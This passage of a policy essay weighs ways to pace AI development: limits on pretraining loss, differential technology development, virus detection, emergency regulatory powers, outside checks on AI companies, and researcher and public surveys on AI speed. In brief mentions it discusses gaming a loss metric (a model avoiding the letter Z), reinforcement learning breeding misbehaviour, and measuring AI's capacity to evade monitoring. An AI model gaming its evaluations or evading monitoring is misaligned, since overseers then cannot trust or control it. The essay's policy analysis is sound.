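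Progress has sped up so much that any such limit could come into force quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If a limit were set 0.1 below the best model's loss on that scale, models would reach it in less than eight months at the new pace, compared with four and a half years at the old one.

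Kaplan sees three drawbacks. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of ability. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

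Companies could also make their loss look worse without making their models less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, because it would treat every word containing a Z as impossible. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan also worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misbehaviour.

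Even honest companies might report figures that aren't comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5. Measuring loss per page would remove that difference.

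Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a start, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies will discover better algorithms during the slowdown and use them all at once when it ends. That would give institutions less time to react than steady progress would, so the group would also limit research into algorithms.

### Whether people would use the extra time

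A delay helps only if people use the extra time. Suppose a treaty on self-spreading vaccines takes three years to negotiate, and the first such vaccine is a year away. If governments start negotiating now, the vaccine will exist for two years without a treaty. Delaying the vaccine by a year cuts that gap to one year. But if governments respond to the delay by starting negotiations a year later, the gap is still two years.

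Most of the proposals would use the time to make AI safer rather than to make people wiser. Pachocki's milestone concerns monitoring AI, and Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can reliably give AI systems human values. Amodei mentions public deliberation but mainly discusses safety research. If safety research succeeded in two years, a slowdown on these terms could end with trustworthy AI and still no law on self-spreading vaccines. The October 2025 statement's condition of public support comes closer to testing political maturity, but the public might support superintelligence without having prepared for what it invents.

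The proposed measurements also focus on AI. Kaplan would add measures of AI's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents, and the use of computing power. These would all help to control AI, but none would show whether a health ministry could assess a new virus. Governments could add their own condition, for example that no limit rises until they have adopted safeguards for most of the dangerous capabilities on a published list.

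The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 used the time because they had a meeting to prepare and guidelines to write. Larsen and Dean likewise propose a specific task for a delay. They estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI ability by about a year, and they want governments to spend that year setting up a more durable system. A year is a short time for that, judging by the record of talks on autonomous weapons.

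### Protective inventions first

Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, aims to change the order in which inventions arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) describe three kinds of invention worth speeding up. The first makes a dangerous technology safer, like the weakened bacteria that biologists used in early genetic engineering. The second defends against it, like vaccines, and the third replaces it, like the substitutes for CFCs.

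Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related strategy called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that mountains helped the Swiss to defend themselves without a powerful ruler, while people on open plains were easier to conquer. He wants inventions that favour defenders in the same way, such as secure software, clean indoor air and early warning of epidemics. He prefers defences that individuals and local groups can use, because they don't require a central authority to decide who is dangerous. In a 2025 essay he suggested, as a possible last resort, cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

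Cryptography is the best recent evidence that defenders can get ahead. The replacement was ready in 2026 because the US government had begun looking for one ten years earlier, to guard against a different threat.

Disease detection shows how the order could matter in biology. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage to look for viruses that nobody has reported. Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people in a city and the number of infections doubles every four days. If sewage testing finds the virus on day 28, about 12,800 people have caught it. If doctors notice it only on day 48, about 410,000 people have caught it, 32 times as many.

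Suppose that amateurs will be able to design such a virus in four years, but a worldwide detection network will take six. If each year of that gap carries a 5% chance of an attack, the total risk is nearly 10%. Finishing the network a year sooner and delaying easy virus design by a year would close the gap and remove that risk. Doubling the speed of both would also help, because virus design would become easy in year two and the network would be ready in year three, leaving a gap of one year. But if AI doubles the speed of virus design while officials still need six years to build the network, the gap grows to four years and the risk to nearly 19%. Faster technology helps defenders only if it speeds up the slow parts of their work, such as hiring staff and getting permission to sample sewers.

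Somebody also has to pay for tests that find nothing in most years. A city that detects an epidemic early protects many other cities, so it has too little reason to pay the whole cost itself. Governments would probably have to share it, and they would need enough vaccines, masks and trained staff to act on a warning. Testing sewage can also intrude on privacy, since it can reveal which drugs a neighbourhood uses.

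### Telling defence from attack in advance

This strategy is hard to apply because people often can't tell which inventions will protect them. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added a gene to mousepox, a virus of mice, while trying to develop a contraceptive for a farm pest. They had inadvertently made a virus that killed mice naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated ones.

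Technology intended for defence can work and still be dangerous. The self-spreading vaccine was a defensive invention, and a fund for such inventions might well have paid for it. A missile defence can encourage a country to attack first. An AI model that predicts how a virus will escape immunity can help people design vaccines or weapons.

Supporters can reply that they don't need to classify every invention, because some cases are fairly clear. A useful test is how much an attacker would gain if everyone had the invention. An attacker would gain almost nothing from germ-killing lamps in schools. A public detection network might help an attacker a little by revealing which changes make a virus hard to spot, so its operators might keep some methods secret. Instructions for making a virus more contagious would help an attacker a lot. Funders could start with the lamps and require more evidence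 for inventions that could help an attacker more.

This reply is convincing for equipment but less so for basic research, whose uses are unknown when it begins. Slowing the dangerous technologies on the list is even harder, because laboratories and governments must hold back. Speeding up the protective ones requires only money and a willing buyer, so one country can begin without waiting for the others.

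### Preparing institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The remedies of MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, begin before the emergency:

- Prevent extreme concentrations of power, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.
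- Put responsible, competent and accountable people in charge of AI.
- Build AI tools that help groups to reason and make agreements.
- Remove rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI.
- Start designing institutions for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings.
- Help the public and officials to understand what may be coming.

Some of these proposals would help under almost any forecast. For example, a civil servant who can use a good AI model is better prepared whether change takes five years or fifty. Others conflict with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to have access to leading AI so that no one of them dominates the rest, but wider access also gives more people the means to do harm, which was Persson and Savulescu's main worry.

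Governments also need staff who understand the technology. In the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. It employed about 140 people and cost roughly $20 million a year, a small sum compared with the harm such expertise might prevent, but Congress stopped funding it to save money. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from RAND, a research institute, that includes regulatory expertise and "break-glass" plans, which officials write before a crisis and use only if one comes.

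### Faster decisions and their checks

The COVID pandemic tested a 2004 American law that lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise medicines quickly in a crisis. In March 2020 the agency authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID patients without evidence from a large trial. It withdrew that permission 79 days later, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The procedure was just as fast for the COVID vaccine from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, which the FDA authorised three weeks after the companies applied in November 2020, but this time the agency based its decision on a trial with more than 40,000 participants.

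Whether speed is worth some extra mistakes depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a normal review takes a year and wrongly approves a dangerous product 5% of the time, while an emergency review takes a month and does so 10% of the time. If 1,000 people die for each month of waiting, the emergency review saves 11,000 lives. If a wrong approval kills 100,000 people before officials can reverse it, the extra mistakes kill 5,000 people on average, so the emergency review is better. But if the product is a self-spreading vaccine that could kill a million people because nobody can recall it, the extra mistakes kill 50,000 people on average, so the normal review is much better.

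An emergency procedure should therefore be fastest for decisions that officials can reverse. It might let a single regulator stop the sale of a new organism for 30 days but require several agencies and the neighbouring countries to agree before anyone releases it. The minister in the vaccine story could already act within a month, but she needed someone with the authority to make her wait.

The most serious objection to stronger institutions is that they may misuse their power. Emergency powers also tend to last. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty years later, because each president renewed it. Legislators can write an expiry date into an emergency power, require a new vote to extend it, and give courts quick access to the evidence. These checks work only if legislators and judges are willing to refuse, and a frightened public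 may not want them to.

AI companies raise the same question of who should check them. Amodei wants mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he thinks the government should be able to block models. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes his call to slow down but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Evaluators inside a company see more than outsiders, but they are a weak check if the company can remove their best evidence from the published report, as Anthropic did with METR's.

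Several checks are safer than one. Amodei would let American states pass stricter laws than the federal government and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he thinks liability alone gives companies too little reason to be careful. Scher and colleagues instead propose a treaty governed by a council that at first has only two members, the United States and China, because fewer members can change the rules faster. Other countries would have less protection if those two made a mistake together.

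### What researchers and the public want

The largest survey of AI researchers found no majority for slowing AI progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

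| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| The current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% of researchers preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. On another question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The survey is also three years old. Progress was much slower in 2023, so a researcher who chose "the current speed" then might prefer a slowdown today.

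The American public is more cautious. In a September poll of US adults, published on 8 October in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Another September poll, covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and worried about jobs.

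These answers don't show that people accept the argument about human maturity. A truck driver might say "too fast" because she expects to lose her job. The AP-NORC question also leaves out the drawbacks of a slowdown. If a third of the 64% would change their minds if a slowdown delayed new cancer treatments by a year, support would fall to about 43%.

Majority support does not predict a law either. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate in April 2013, with 54 votes of the 60 it needed. Voters who mildly favour a rule rarely choose a candidate because of it, while opponents who expect to lose money or a cherished right often do. AI may not divide voters by party as gun control does, because few Americans think either party handles it better. A politician could therefore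 take up the issue, but neither party has an obvious reason to do so.

Polls are probably a better guide to conflicts in which people see the harm near their homes. Data centres became a prominent issue in several races before the midterm elections of November 2026, and local opposition had already stopped some projects. A virus that an AI firm might design next year doesn't provoke that kind of local opposition. Pollsters could learn more by stating the trade-off, for example by asking whether people would accept a year's wait for new vaccines in exchange for a year of independent testing, and whether they would still accept it during an epidemic.
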